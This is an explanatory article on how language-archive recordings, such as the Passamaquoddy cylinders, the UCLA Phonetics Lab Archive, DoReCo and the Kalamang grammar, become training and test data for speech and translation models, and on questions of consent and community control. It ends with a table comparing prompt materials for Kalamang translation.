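# Language archives and recordings as training data for speech and language models, and who controls their use

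## What language archives hold and how recordings become training data

The oldest known surviving ethnographic field recordings are wax cylinders of Passamaquoddy, an Algonquian language of Maine and New Brunswick. The anthropologist Jesse Walter Fewkes made them in Calais, Maine, over three days in March 1890. He was preparing for an expedition to the American Southwest and wanted to try out Edison's phonograph first. According to the Library of Congress's *Ancestral Voices*, he filled thirty-six cylinders with songs, legends, creation stories and vocabulary, most of it from two men, Peter Selmore and Newell Josephs. Each cylinder ran for only two or three minutes, so Fewkes recorded only fragments. Damage ruined five of the cylinders, leaving thirty-one in the collection.

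Linguists, missionaries, broadcasters and communities have recorded and written down thousands of languages, usually to document them, teach them or preach in them. Engineers now use much of this material to train and test software that turns speech into text (automatic speech recognition, or ASR), reads text aloud in a synthetic voice (text-to-speech, or TTS) or translates. They have far more English audio than any archive holds, but for a small language, a few linguists' tapes and a recorded New Testament may be nearly all the speech available for training. This gives old recordings a value their makers did not expect and raises the question of who may decide about the new use.

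Fewkes's Passamaquoddy cylinders went to Harvard's Peabody Museum, which gave them to the Library of Congress in the 1970s. In the 1980s Library staff took cassette copies of old cylinders to about a hundred tribal communities. David Francis, a Passamaquoddy language specialist, transcribed four of the Fewkes cylinders from the returned copies, according to Mukurtu's *Passamaquoddy People*, the community's own online archive. In 2015 the Library's engineers played the originals on a modern cylinder machine and cleaned up the sound, and Passamaquoddy listeners said they could understand much more. Three years later Dwayne Tomah sang one of the songs in public, which nobody had done for 128 years, according to the Library of Congress (2018).

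### Archives, depositors and deposits

A language archive preserves recordings, transcripts and texts of languages and sets the conditions for using them. Nineteen archives and collections belong to DELAMAN, the international network of such archives. Most are in universities and libraries, but members also include SIL International, a Christian organisation of linguists and Bible translators, and an institute of the Standing Rock Sioux Tribe.

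The depositor is the person who places material in an archive and agrees the conditions of access. PARADISEC, an Australian archive for the Pacific and neighbouring regions, takes deposits from linguists, ethnographers, ethnomusicologists and other researchers. The Endangered Languages Archive (ELAR) began in 2002 to hold material from one grant programme, the Endangered Languages Documentation Programme (ELDP), and its depositors are mainly that programme's grantees. Speakers themselves are less often the depositors.

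The collection that won DELAMAN's 2026 award shows what a full deposit looks like. Wesley dos Santos documented three varieties of Kawahíva, spoken in northwest Brazil, and deposited the recordings in ELAR. They include audio and video of songs, interviews, stories and conversation, and of elicitation, in which the linguist asks for particular words or sentences. Dos Santos added transcriptions, Portuguese translations, and glosses, which label each meaningful part of a word in order. For example, the Turkish word *evlerimde*, "in my houses", is glossed as house-plural-my-in. Since most people in the community no longer speak the language, dos Santos also recorded spoken explanations in Portuguese. Few deposits are this complete, and many older ones contain only tapes with a few labels.

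The last component is metadata, the catalogue information about who spoke, where, when and under what conditions. The Library of Congress's record *Passamaquoddy description of the Snake song and dance* covers one cylinder recording, two minutes and forty-one seconds long. It includes the performer's name, the date, the digital files made from the cylinder, and a note that Fewkes got the month wrong in his spoken introduction. Passamaquoddy elders and leaders supplied the Passamaquoddy title and transcription in 2019. The record also carries three Traditional Knowledge Labels, notices that a community attaches to material about itself. One, *Ma yut monuwasiw* ("this is not sold"), rules out commercial use.

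### Who may open a file

Access conditions are the rules attached to an archived item. For example, the University of Texas at Austin runs the Archive of the Indigenous Languages of Latin America (AILLA), which has *Graded Access Levels* that a depositor can set for a whole collection or for one file.

| Level | Who can open the file | What ends the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Public access | Anyone who creates an account and accepts the conditions of use | No restriction |
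| 2. Curation in progress | People who have the depositor's password | The depositor must renegotiate every five years, or the archive decides |
| 3. Temporary embargo | No outside user before a set date | The date passes and the file becomes public |
| 4. Controlled access | People who get permission from the depositor or another named controller | If the controller stops answering, the archive's manager decides |

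AILLA requires depositors to give a reason for any restriction. Its list of reasons includes ritual language, the wishes of the speaker's family, child speakers, an unfinished thesis and failure to obtain informed consent. It recommends public access for anything that is not sacred, dangerous or embarrassing for the speakers. Other archives divide access slightly differently. ELAR's *How to use the archive* distinguishes files open to everyone, files for registered users and files for people whose access request has been approved.

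"Open" in these schemes seldom means free for any purpose. ELAR's users agree to use materials only for non-commercial private research or education, and not to pass anything on without written agreement. AILLA's *Conditions of Use* also forbid commercial use. These terms bind people who register and accept them, but companies can scrape collections that are openly available on the web, copying them automatically in bulk. GLAM-E Lab's *Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline* describes how, from late 2024, museums and libraries reported bots that copied entire online collections to build AI training sets, sometimes until the servers failed.

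### One hour of tape

Suppose a linguist in 1974 recorded an elder telling stories for an hour on reel tape and wrote out the words in a notebook. Turning that hour into training data takes a series of steps, each with its own requirements.

The first step is digitising. An engineer plays the tape at normal speed while a converter measures the signal many thousands of times a second. This requires a playable tape and a working machine, and an hour of tape takes at least an hour. Archives keep very detailed files; the Library's preservation copy of the Snake song cylinder is 93 megabytes for two minutes and forty-one seconds of sound. Speech models usually need much less detail, commonly 16,000 measurements a second, or 57.6 million for an hour of sound.

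Next, software or a person cuts the file at the pauses into utterances of a few seconds and keeps only the elder speaking the language, discarding the linguist's questions, remarks in English and long silences. If forty minutes remain, in 480 clips averaging five seconds each, they contain 4,800 words at two words a second. The loss can be much heavier. *Not always about you* (Liu, Richardson and colleagues, 2022) examines the problem through three invented communities. The smallest, Coyote, has a handful of fluent speakers, most of them elders. After five years of work it has sixteen hours of transcribed recordings, of which six are wholly in the language.

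Each clip then needs a transcript. Transcripts in recent deposits often carry time codes, because linguists write them in software that links each line to a stretch of sound. The 1974 notebook has no time codes, so somebody types it up and an alignment program finds the stretch of audio that best fits each word. The spelling must also be consistent, which can take a lot of work. Linguists and anthropologists have left Coyote with eight ways of writing its language, for example. If there is no notebook, a fluent speaker or an advanced learner must transcribe the recording by ear. There may be only a few such people, and they are usually busy teaching. Linguists call this the transcription bottleneck.

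Training itself has two stages. The first, pre-training, can use speech recordings without transcripts. In one common method, the training program blanks out short stretches of sound and adjusts the model's weights, the many millions of numbers that determine its output, until the model can pick the missing piece from a set of candidates. The quantity of audio matters most at this stage, so engineers pool thousands of hours in many languages, and the elder's hour makes little difference by itself. Developers of text-based language models would want the transcript, translation and glosses instead, but 4,800 words is very little compared with the trillions used to train a large model.

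The same hour can matter a great deal in fine-tuning. The training program takes a clip, compares the model's text with the notebook's, and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the mismatch, going through all the clips many times. If the pre-trained model is good, surprisingly little material can produce a usable recogniser. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Documenting Endangered Languages* (2026) describes one for Ikema Miyakoan, an endangered language of Okinawa, built from 6.33 hours of speech that the researchers recorded with the community. The team added it to the software that linguists use for transcribing, so that a person can correct a machine's draft. Text-to-speech models instead learn to turn text into sound. They need clean recordings, preferably of one person, and the synthetic voice usually resembles that person's.

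The engineers keep some clips, say 40 of the 480, out of training to test the model. Keeping out a whole story or a whole speaker is better. If clips from one story are in both the training and test sets, the same names and phrases will appear in both, and the score will overstate how well the model handles new recordings.

### Counting a recogniser's mistakes

The usual score is the word error rate (WER). Engineers line up the recogniser's output with a correct transcript and count the words that it substituted (S), deleted (D) or inserted (I). They divide the sum by the number of words actually spoken (N):

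WER = (S + D + I) / N

If a speaker says "my grandmother went down to the river before the rain" and the recogniser returns "my grandmother went to the liver before the big rain", it has deleted "down", substituted "liver" for "river" and inserted "big". Three errors in a ten-word sentence give a word error rate (WER) of 30%. Because insertions count as errors, a bad recogniser can score above 100%.

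WER tends to be higher for languages with long words, because one wrong letter makes the whole word count as an error. The Snake song's Passamaquoddy title is *Pomka Athusossuwiye*. If a recogniser gets one letter of the second word wrong, its WER is 50%. The character error rate, which applies the same formula to letters and spaces, would be 1 in 19, about 5%. The Ikema recogniser's best score, 14.8%, is a character error rate, so it cannot be compared directly with another system's WER.

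Whether a WER is good enough depends on the job. In Liu and colleagues' account, the best-supported community has sixty hours of audio and a WER below 20%, while Coyote has six hours and a WER just under 40%. An engineer would consider Coyote's WER poor, and on the imagined tape it would mean some 1,900 mistakes in forty minutes of speech. Liu and colleagues argue that it may still be good enough for a first draft, which learners can correct faster than they could transcribe from scratch, and that the corrected text then becomes new training data.

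### What stays in the model

After training, the engineers can delete the digital copy of the tape and the model will work as before. The weights contain no file of the elder's story, but they do carry its effects, including which sounds go with which spellings, which words tend to follow each other, and, in a text-to-speech model, something close to a voice. Large language models can also reproduce passages from their training text word for word, especially passages that appeared in it many times. *AI Training Requests and Unique Cultural Collections* (2026), a joint statement on how libraries and archives should handle such requests, treats material absorbed into weights as impossible to remove with current methods.

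The metadata tends to be lost first when recordings become training data. Fine-tuning a speech recogniser uses audio and text, while the speaker's name, the community's label and the ban on commercial use are stored in other fields of the catalogue. Unless an engineer deliberately keeps this information with the training data, nothing links it to the finished model.

This makes some archive rules hard to apply. PARADISEC's *Access Conditions* now contain a paragraph on AI. Companies with permission to use password-protected data may develop algorithms with it, including speech recognition, but may not include the data themselves in models. Users may upload recordings to outside services only if those services undertake not to keep them. The rule on uploads is clear enough, but the rule on models can be read in two ways. It can mean that a company may train a recogniser as long as it does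 not distribute the recordings with it, or that a company may test its methods on the data but not release weights trained on them. The first reading permits nearly everything that a commercial developer wants. Depositors may also not know about the AI paragraph, because the form they sign, PARADISEC's *Deposit of Material* (2026), has a version of the archive's conditions without it as an appendix.

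### What speakers agreed to

Nobody in 1890 or 1974 could have asked a speaker about using a recording as training data. Older recordings may have no record of any agreement on later use. In *Ethical issues in legacy language resources*, O'Meara and Good point out that linguists may have made such tapes without discussing archives or restrictions. They don't attribute this to carelessness, since few people foresaw what would become possible. They also met linguists who preferred to keep quiet about their old tapes because they feared that questions about rights would disrupt an arrangement that worked.

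Robinson (2009), in *Informed consent among analog people in a digital world*, candidly describes one such conversation. Robinson spent a year in the northern Philippines with speakers of Dupaningan Agta, a language of about 1,400 people, most of whom could not read. Robinson told them the aim was a dictionary, since few would have known what a descriptive grammar was. Robinson then explained that the machine was recording and asked whether it was all right to "share the recording with my companions". Everyone agreed. Robinson did not mention the internet or an archive, and later regretted not asking who should be allowed to see the material, with choices ranging from nobody to everyone.

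Robinson concludes that a linguist cannot get consent to all future uses, because nobody knows what they will be, and that keeping material off the web on the speakers' behalf is as paternalistic as publishing it on their behalf. This is a strong argument about publication, since the Agta speakers were pleased that others would hear them and learn about their language, and a reader on another continent is not so different from a companion. It is much less certain that the argument applies to a company's speech product, because the conversations with the speakers did not cover machines that would use the language themselves, let alone a synthetic voice modelled on a speaker's own.

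Later consent forms are more detailed. *Linguistic Fieldwork* (Bowern 2007), a widely used guide, includes a sample form on which speakers can ask the linguist to contact them before anyone uses their material for a new purpose. That option would cover AI training, provided someone can still find the speaker. AILLA asks depositors to check that contributors agree to publication over the internet, and to use their own judgement if the contributors have died. ELDP's *Terms and Conditions* require an explanation of how the data will be used, stored, archived and shared, and a right to withdraw at any time. They do not list AI training among the topics to explain, and withdrawal has little effect once a developer has released a model trained on the data.

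Projects that set out to build speech technology can ask speakers directly for consent to that use. *Designing Speech Technologies for Australian Aboriginal English* (2025) describes one such project, in which the University of Western Australia's ethics board and Google's legal and privacy teams reviewed the consent forms. Indigenous research assistants are to screen the recordings and erase culturally unsafe material, such as stories of particular people or of trauma, before anyone shares the data. Some communities' platforms prohibit AI use by default. kiyânaw, which hosts Indigenous-language audio and a database, bars AI training, fine-tuning and evaluation without prior written consent from the community and every contributor.

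### Consent, sovereignty and three kinds of control

Free, prior and informed consent is agreement that people give without pressure, before the use begins, and knowing what it involves. In Indigenous-rights law, a people gives it collectively, through its own institutions. ELDP uses the phrase for the consent of each participant, which is closer to informed consent in medical and social research. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Indigenous Language Revitalization* (Pine 2026), a guide that Pine wrote with the First Peoples' Cultural Council of British Columbia and the Endangered Languages Project, adds the word "continued", meaning that developers should ask again before they release a model or its training data.

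Indigenous data sovereignty is the claim that Indigenous peoples have the right to govern data about them, their lands and their languages, wherever the data are held. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance's CARE principles (Collective benefit, Authority to control, Responsibility and Ethics) require that Indigenous peoples benefit from data about them and have authority over how the data are used, and that those who work with the data be accountable for how they do so. Under the OCAP principles of the First Nations of Canada (Ownership, Control, Access and Possession), a First Nation collectively owns its information, decides how others collect and use it, can access it wherever it is held, and preferably has physical possession of it.

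OCAP's insistence on possession makes sense because different parties can easily end up with different kinds of control over a recording. Copyright, the legal right to allow or forbid copying, may belong to a linguist, a speaker, an employer or heirs, while whoever holds the tape or server has physical custody. O'Meara and Good note that when the copyright owner dies, the right will usually pass to the heirs and not to whoever has the tapes. On PARADISEC's form, a depositor who signs as "owner" claims only the physical copy, not the intellectual property or traditional knowledge in it. The signature still authorizes the archive to decide on access and use, in line with its duties to the community.

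Community authority is a people's claim to decide what happens to its own knowledge, regardless of what an individual has signed. In an invented case from Musgrave and Thieberger's *Hypothetically Speaking*, a linguist publishes an elder's story that reveals where a medicinal plant grows. The linguist has the elder's signed consent, but the elder has died, and the community objects that the knowledge was never one person's to give away.

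It can be hard to define who belongs to a community. O'Meara and Good worked on an archive for Onondaga, an Iroquoian language of New York and Ontario, with Percy Abrams, an Onondaga linguist. The Iroquois trace descent through the mother, so Abrams's children are Tuscarora, like their mother, and a rule that opened recordings only to Onondaga nationals would limit what his children could hear.

The Library of Congress has custody of the Fewkes cylinders, but Passamaquoddy people say in *Passamaquoddy Traditional Knowledge Labels* that they consider themselves the authority over the recordings, whoever the "legal owners" may be. The Library obtained the consent of the Tribe and the Peabody Museum before putting the cylinders online. It displays the Tribe's labels and asks users to follow them, but leaves them to assess whether any further use is legal.

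## Fieldwork recordings reissued as speech datasets: the UCLA Phonetics Lab Archive

The Phonetics Laboratory of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) published its recordings in 314 languages under one licence, whereas the Library of Congress had one tribe to consult before it put the Fewkes cylinders online. Phoneticians and engineers have since made part of the UCLA collection into datasets for speech technology. They rely on whatever consent the original linguists obtained from the speakers.

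### Half a century of word lists

Peter Ladefoged, who founded the laboratory, made about half of the recordings, and his students and colleagues made the rest. *UCLA creates digital archive of unique languages*, a 2008 radio report by Guzman-Lopez, includes tape of a session on 15 August 1994 in a village in the Niger delta. Ladefoged asked Miller Ibiapuowuma for the Defaka word for "wing". Ibiapuowuma said *para*, Ladefoged noticed that this is the word for "leg", and Ibiapuowuma corrected it to *apa* and repeated it. Much of the archive consists of word lists that linguists drew up to cover the sounds of a language.

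A National Science Foundation grant of just over $1 million, which ran from 1994 to 1999, paid for much of the later fieldwork. According to the grant's summary, the team planned to go where linguists already working on a language invited them. The one-paragraph summary does not cover what terms the team would agree on with speakers.

A second, much smaller grant paid for putting the recordings online between 2004 and 2008. According to the National Science Foundation's *Broadening access to UCLA Phonetics Data*, the plan was to offer downloads to "qualified scholars", and virtually all the recorded speakers of endangered languages were over 60. Ladefoged died during the project, and his colleague Russ Schuh finished it with the help of undergraduates, who digitised tapes and word lists. Most of the material is fieldwork, but some recordings were made for undergraduate term papers, according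 to the UCLA Linguistics Department Newsletter.

By the time the archive was complete, access was no longer restricted to scholars. Anyone could download the files under a Creative Commons licence that required credit and ruled out commercial use.

It is unclear whether the laboratory could license everything in the archive. On its older teaching site, which Peter and Jenny Ladefoged compiled from the same collection, the lab states that it cannot give permission to use the audio files elsewhere because they "belong to many different people". The teaching site may include recordings by outsiders, which could explain why its terms differ from the archive's. But a licence passes on only the rights that the licensor holds, and the archive contains work by Peter Ladefoged, his colleagues and many students, as well as the voices of several hundred speakers.

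### Matching the words to the sound

The archive was awkward to use for machine learning because each language had long audio files and a table of words in phonetic symbols, with nothing to show where in the audio each word occurred. Li, Mortensen and colleagues (2021) set out to link the two in *Multilingual Phonetic Dataset for Low Resource Speech Recognition*. They wanted data for phone recognition, in which software transcribes individual sounds (phones) instead of words, so it can work on a language that has no standard spelling.

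Their program crawled the archive's web pages and copied the tables and audio. It then cut each recording at the pauses and used an existing phone recogniser to make a rough transcription of each piece. For each word in the table, it looked for the piece whose sounds were closest. This matched only about 5% of the words correctly. The recordings were full of instructions and small talk missing from the tables, and the recogniser had never been trained on most of the languages.

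Three changes raised the figure to 38%. The most important was assuming that speakers said the words in the order of the list. The program also counted similar sounds as near misses, and it merged runs of vowels or consonants that the recogniser produced in place of a single sound. Experts then checked the matches online, and the program used each correction to update its remaining guesses. The linguist and the speaker usually took turns, so if the first two words were in pieces 10 and 12, the third was probably in piece 14. These updates raised accuracy to 56%, and the experts fixed the rest by hand.

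The first version had 6,880 utterances, most of them single words, in 106 languages. Li and colleagues do not discuss the speakers' consent or the archive's licence in their paper.

The UCLA dataset was proposed for training and testing "universal" phone recognisers, which are meant to work on any language. *Hierarchical Softmax for End-to-End Low-resource Multilingual Speech Recognition* (2022) trained such a model on 87 of the languages, using 1.86 hours of recordings, an average of about 77 seconds per language. *Tusom2021* (2021), which presents a dataset for an endangered language of India, says the UCLA set should be useful for testing recognisers. It cautions that rare sounds are far more common in the set than in ordinary speech, because the recordings were meant to demonstrate as wide a range of sounds as possible.

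### VoxAngeles

In *Phonetic Segmentation of the UCLA Phonetics Lab Archive*, Chodroff, Pažon and colleagues (2024) started with the 95 languages then in Li and colleagues' release and marked where each sound begins and ends. They called the resulting dataset VoxAngeles.

A forced aligner is a program that marks where each sound in a recording begins and ends. It needs a model of how each sound is pronounced, and nobody had one for each of the 95 languages. The team used a model trained on more than 3,700 hours of English from several countries. They replaced each symbol the model did not know with the symbol for the nearest English sound, ran the aligner, and then restored the original symbols. Two trained annotators checked the files and corrected the boundaries. They left about 37% of the boundaries unchanged, and 71% of the program's boundaries were within 20 milliseconds of the corrected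 position.

They also compared the transcriptions with scans of the field notes and changed about 1,354 of them, a quarter of the dataset. Some symbols were obsolete, and others had disappeared or changed when Li and colleagues' program copied the web pages. The archive's own typed lists also had errors, such as a Danish word for "cantata" without its *n*. The team removed 64 files, mostly because of noise, but one Igbo clip because it had only the linguist's voice on it.

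The corrected corpus has 5,445 recordings of single words, with 22,825 marked sounds of 568 different types. It has one speaker per language and a median of 49 words per language. Its main purpose is comparing languages. Chodroff and colleagues tested an old claim that people everywhere say vowels like "ee" at a slightly higher pitch than vowels like "ah". This was true of the speakers in 39 of 53 languages, and the effect was reliable across the whole sample. But only four of the 39 languages had enough data to establish the effect for that language alone.

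They also recommend VoxAngeles for speech technology. *POWSM* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025) used it to test how well a phone recogniser trained on other data works on unfamiliar languages.

### Trusting the collectors

Chodroff and colleagues published an ethics statement with the corpus, which Li's team had not done. They write that "we have entrusted the original collectors with having collected speaker consent", and they assume that the collectors knew the communities' norms about recording. In their view, the new corpus does not worsen any ethical concern that the public archive already raised, and its non-commercial licence prevents exploitation for profit. They acknowledge that some communities may have developed concerns about "digital colonization" since the recordings were made, and they promise to honour removal requests from speakers, their descendants or their language communities.

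Part of this argument is persuasive. The linguists worked closely with the speakers, and Ian Maddieson, who did much of this research with Ladefoged, told the team that some speakers had asked to be credited by name. People who ask for credit presumably expect others to hear the recording. A list of words for wings and legs also seldom reveals anything private or sacred, and one speaker's 49 words are far too few to build a speech recogniser for a language.

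The trust is still hard to check because it extends to many collectors over four decades, including undergraduates who needed a recording for a term paper. Chodroff and colleagues cite the conversation with Maddieson but no consent records. Even if every speaker agreed, they agreed to a linguist's study of sounds. The claim that a reissue makes nothing worse also leaves out the work it took to make the archive usable. Li and colleagues had treated the missing links between words and audio as the main obstacle, and removing it made the recordings attractive to engineers. The added risk is small for 5,445 words, but the same reasoning would be much riskier for hours of stories or conversation.

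Other compilers have been more exact about what they do not know. *CANDOR* (2026) combines 61 collections for research on dysarthria, slurred or weak speech caused by damage to the nervous system. It reports consent records for individual participants in only a small subset of the collections. For the others, it documents who had custody of the data, who gave permission and how the files reached the compilers, and states that this does not establish consent for every participant. Such records would be much harder to produce for tapes from 1965, but a compiler could at least state whether any exist for each language.

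### What a removal request can reach

If a speaker's grandchild asked for the recordings to be taken down, the VoxAngeles team could find them easily, because the corpus has only one speaker per language, and could delete them from its public repository. That would stop new downloads of the most carefully corrected copy.

Other people control the other copies. The original archive's website gives an email address for questions, comments and error reports, but no removal procedure, and the data repository registry re3data lists the archive as closed since 2009 in its entry *UCLA Phonetics Lab Archive*. Li and colleagues' release is a separate copy, as is a cleaned-up version of it in 97 languages that a developer, Michael Bennie, put on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Ecosyste.ms' *ucla-ipa-phonetic-corpus*. Bennie's terms require anyone who adapts the data to share the result under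 the same licence. Chodroff and colleagues describe the archive's licence as one without that condition and did not apply the condition to VoxAngeles, so the same recordings now circulate under two sets of rules. Nobody can trace private downloads. A Creative Commons licence also lasts as long as the copyright, and a licensor cannot take it back from people who already have the files and keep to its terms.

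The effect of deleting recordings on a model depends on how its developers used them. If they used the recordings only for testing, as with POWSM, the speaker's voice had no effect on the weights, and deleting the clips would change only future test scores. If they trained on the recordings, the influence remains in the weights after the clips are deleted. A developer could retrain a small model without the 77 seconds of one language using little compute, but Chodroff and colleagues' promise does not bind any other developer.

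So the promise has some value, mainly because it gives a family or community a way to reach someone who will act. It could do more if the team published a list of removed recordings, so that people with other copies could delete them too.

### Three ways of asking the linguist

DoReCo, short for Language Documentation Reference Corpus, began in March 2019 as a French-German project. According to ELAR's *Introducing DoReCo* (2019), it draws on linguists' documentation of small and often endangered languages. It now offers more than 100 hours of mostly narrative recordings in 53 languages. The linguists who made the recordings supplied the data, resolved inconsistencies and chose the licence.

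DoReCo's default licence is CC BY, which requires only credit and allows commercial use. In a 2023 talk, the DoReCo team explained that corpus creators could add restrictions to respect agreements with the speakers' community. This is better than VoxAngeles's arrangement, because the person who decides usually knows the speakers and can remember what they were told. But the linguist still speaks for the community, and if the linguist adds no restrictions, companies can use the recordings in commercial speech products. In one later dataset, 14 of the 18 DoReCo languages have the plain CC BY licence.

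DoReCo (2019) planned to store only annotations and link to recordings in their home archives, where each archive's access conditions would have applied. By 2023 the project was hosting the audio for most of the languages itself.

Anyone who uses DoReCo data must cite each language's dataset separately and name its creator. Aznar (2024), in *Nisvai DoReCo dataset*, repeats the warning that citing DoReCo as a whole is not enough. *The taste of IPA* (2023), which presents a system for finding spoken keywords in any language, lists the datasets for Cabécar, Dalabon, Teop, Warlpiri and other languages individually. Aznar's page gives credit as the reason for the rule, but separate citations also allow a linguist who learns of a community's objection to search the literature for projects that used the recordings.

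*Wav2Gloss* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Fieldwork corpus, which covers the 18 DoReCo languages. The corpus has about 71 hours of speech in 37 languages, including Kalamang, the subject of the next section. He, Choi and colleagues wanted software that would produce a transcription, glosses and a translation directly from a recording.

To be included, a language needed audio, glosses and a permissive licence. The team accepted only Creative Commons licences that allow derivative works, because they considered a cleaned and reformatted dataset a derivative work. They describe this as a layperson's reading. For Pangloss, a French collection of field recordings in the COCOON repository, the team gathered all the annotation files in the Pangloss format and checked them for glosses, then for a suitable licence and finally for quality. Only Slavomolisano, a Slavic language of southern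 Italy, and Balkan Romani passed all three checks.

For Ainu, a nearly extinct language of northern Japan, the team scraped 38 folktales by two speakers from the website of a Japanese research institute. The corpus's authors gave the team permission to share the data. The team does not report asking any Ainu organisation. In all these cases, only other researchers were asked, if anyone was.

He and colleagues write that the linguists collected the data mostly for documentation and to support communities, and that other people may use the new tools for something else. They say the recordings were made with consent but still contain sensitive material, which they did not anonymise, and they ask users to respect the speakers' privacy. They also acknowledge that some speakers may not regard such technology as a benefit. The best models got about 37% of characters wrong when transcribing languages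 they had trained on and 59% on others, which the team considers too poor for practical use.

They left out three of the largest archives, TLA (a Dutch archive), ELAR and PARADISEC, mostly because they lacked the time to obtain rights language by language. As a result, the dataset mostly covers languages whose linguists had already chosen an open licence. It excludes collections that require a custodian's permission, such as the Muruwari recordings discussed later. Li, Chang and colleagues tested their recogniser on 45 DoReCo languages because earlier researchers had dropped others from the set, mostly over their licences.

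### What field projects wrote in 2026

Papers on newer field corpora usually have a paragraph on consent. *Oral to Web* (Rashid, 2026) describes a government-funded corpus of 42 minority language varieties of Bangladesh, with about 107 hours of audio. Before recording, the team met with communities and explained the aims, methods and intended use of the data. All speakers gave informed consent, and community members reviewed the finished dataset for their language.

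This is far more consultation than the UCLA speakers are known to have had. Control of the data after publication is less settled. The data are on a government website with "no access restrictions", and the project plans to build speech recognisers, synthetic voices and translation systems. Rashid does not specify whether the meetings covered these. Under "data sovereignty", the paper describes public hosting for the communities' benefit, which falls well short of a community's right to govern its data. Rashid leaves community control and the right to withdraw to future phases of the project.

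Each entry in the corpus also has a field for the speaker's name. The corpus has 125 minutes of audio in Rengmitcha, which has about six speakers left, all over 60. Removing the names would hardly hide those speakers from anyone who knows the community.

The Ikema Miyakoan team, whose recogniser was described in the previous section, marked personal names in the transcripts so that users can remove those passages automatically. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Documenting Endangered Languages* reports that all speakers gave informed consent. The paper contradicts itself about release. Its introduction says the dataset and the model are public, but its ethics statement restricts the recordings to research and documentation and makes "any future public release" of the dataset depend on consulting the community. If the introduction is right, that consultation should already have taken place,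 but the paper does not describe it. The paper also does not explain how a speaker could withdraw.

*Saar-Voice* (2026), a project on the dialects of the Saarland in Germany, told speakers that they could withdraw consent at any time. But it recorded no identifying information and stored every voice under a random number. Unless somebody keeps a separate list of names and numbers, the team would have to recognise a speaker's voice to find the right files. The Bangladesh corpus includes names, which makes the speakers easy for anyone to find, but it has no procedure yet for removing their recordings.

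## Kalamang: a linguist's grammar and recordings given to language models

Kalamang is one of the 37 languages in the Fieldwork corpus, but engineers know it mainly for a translation test built around a printed grammar. About 130 people speak it, in two villages on the largest of the Karas Islands, off the coast of Indonesian New Guinea. The linguist Eline Visser did eleven months of fieldwork there for a doctorate at Lund University in Sweden. Visser based *A grammar of Kalamang* mainly on more than fifteen hours of speech that the project recorded and transcribed between 2015 and 2019. The book has more than 1,000 example sentences.

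Visser also deposited the recordings in an archive at Lund and published a dictionary. For the speakers, Visser made a free phone app that translates 3,800 Kalamang words into Indonesian and English, and a children's book of a traditional tale, illustrated by local schoolchildren.

In 2023 Visser, Garrett Tanzer of Google and three researchers from Stanford and Oxford published *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book*. The test, usually called MTOB (Machine Translation from One Book), measures how well a language model can use reference works alone to translate a language that was missing from its training data. Kalamang suited the test because it hardly appears on the web and has no large close relative that a model could guess from.

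### A language in a prompt

The materials are Visser's grammar of about 500 pages, a word list, and 400 Kalamang sentences with English translations. They go into the prompt, the text a user sends to a model, followed by one new sentence to translate. There are fifty test sentences in each direction.

"The dog ate the fish" is *bal se sorat na* in Kalamang. The word list has *bal* for dog, *sor* for fish and *na* for eat, but putting these in English order is wrong. A Kalamang speaker puts the verb last, adds *at* to *sor* to mark the fish as the thing eaten, and uses the small word *se*, roughly "already". The grammar explains the ending and the word order, and one of its example sentences contains both.

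In 2023 the book was too long for most models, so Tanzer's team used software to pick out relevant material, such as sentence pairs containing words spelled much like those in the test sentence.

The score, called chrF, compares the model's translation with a correct one by counting the strings of characters they share. P is the share of the model's strings that also occur in the correct translation, and R is the share of the correct translation's strings that the model produced:

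chrF = 5PR / (4P + R)

If the correct word is "fishing" and the model writes "fished", the words share the two-letter strings *fi*, *is* and *sh*. These are three of the five such strings in the model's word and three of the six in the correct one, so P is 60%, R is 50% and the score is about 52. The full calculation uses strings of one to six characters. The score gives partial credit for a right stem with a wrong ending, which a count of whole words would mark as wrong. But guesses also earn some points, so a score of 15 may come from guessing alone.

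For comparison, Tanzer learned some Kalamang from the same materials. According to the newsletter *True Zero-shot MT*, he read the grammar for more than ten hours and then translated the test sentences over several weeks, looking things up as he went. He scored 57.0 translating into Kalamang, and the best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, scored 45.8.

### Gemini and the whole book

In February 2024 Google introduced Gemini 1.5 Pro, which accepted prompts of up to a million tokens (words or pieces of words). The whole grammar, word list and sentence collection fitted into one prompt, and the model scored 59.1 for translation into Kalamang, two points above Tanzer. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist for AI, highlighted the result on social media. Slator's *Google AI Chief Touts Ultra Low Resource Machine Translation* quotes a sceptic who asked whether any of the 200 or so people able to judge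 the translations had been consulted.

Google had the same non-fluent learner rate both the model's Kalamang translations and his own, as Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) point out in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*. They add that the test sentences are few, short and easy, and that the learner may have picked up some Kalamang from the test itself. The model's two-point lead over him on fifty sentences is too small to show that it was better. When Shaw, Mee and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book*, they estimated an uncertainty of about three points on its score of 58.2. Google's claim that the model reached a level similar to a person learning from the same content is fair, but that person was a beginner, and nobody has measured how far either was from a fluent speaker.

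Shaw and colleagues came closer to measuring whether speakers could use a model's translations. They studied Kanuri, a language of about 9.7 million people around Lake Chad. They gave GPT-4.1 a 1981 grammar and a dictionary, and native speakers compared its translations with those of other native speakers. The model's chrF scores were at most 24 on everyday and medical sentences, which were longer and harder than the Kalamang ones. On a scale where 100 means that judges could not tell the machine from a native speaker, it got no more than 15 for fluency and 35 for accuracy. A linguist who had only the same books did about as well as the model. If the Kanuri results apply to Kalamang, a good Kalamang score on easy sentences is weak evidence that speakers could use the translations.

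### Grammar or example sentences

Aycock and colleagues also asked which part of the book caused the improvement. They separated its example sentences and word translations from its explanations, and put each part into prompts for Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller and cheaper model than the one Google had featured. They scored the results with chrF++, a variant of chrF that also counts matching words and word pairs.

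| Material in the prompt | Length in words and punctuation marks | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Examples only | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole grammar | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Examples, word list and 400 more sentence pairs | 29,400 | 40.7 | 46.6 |
| Whole grammar, word list and 400 more sentence pairs | 113,400 | 43.7 | 46.1 |

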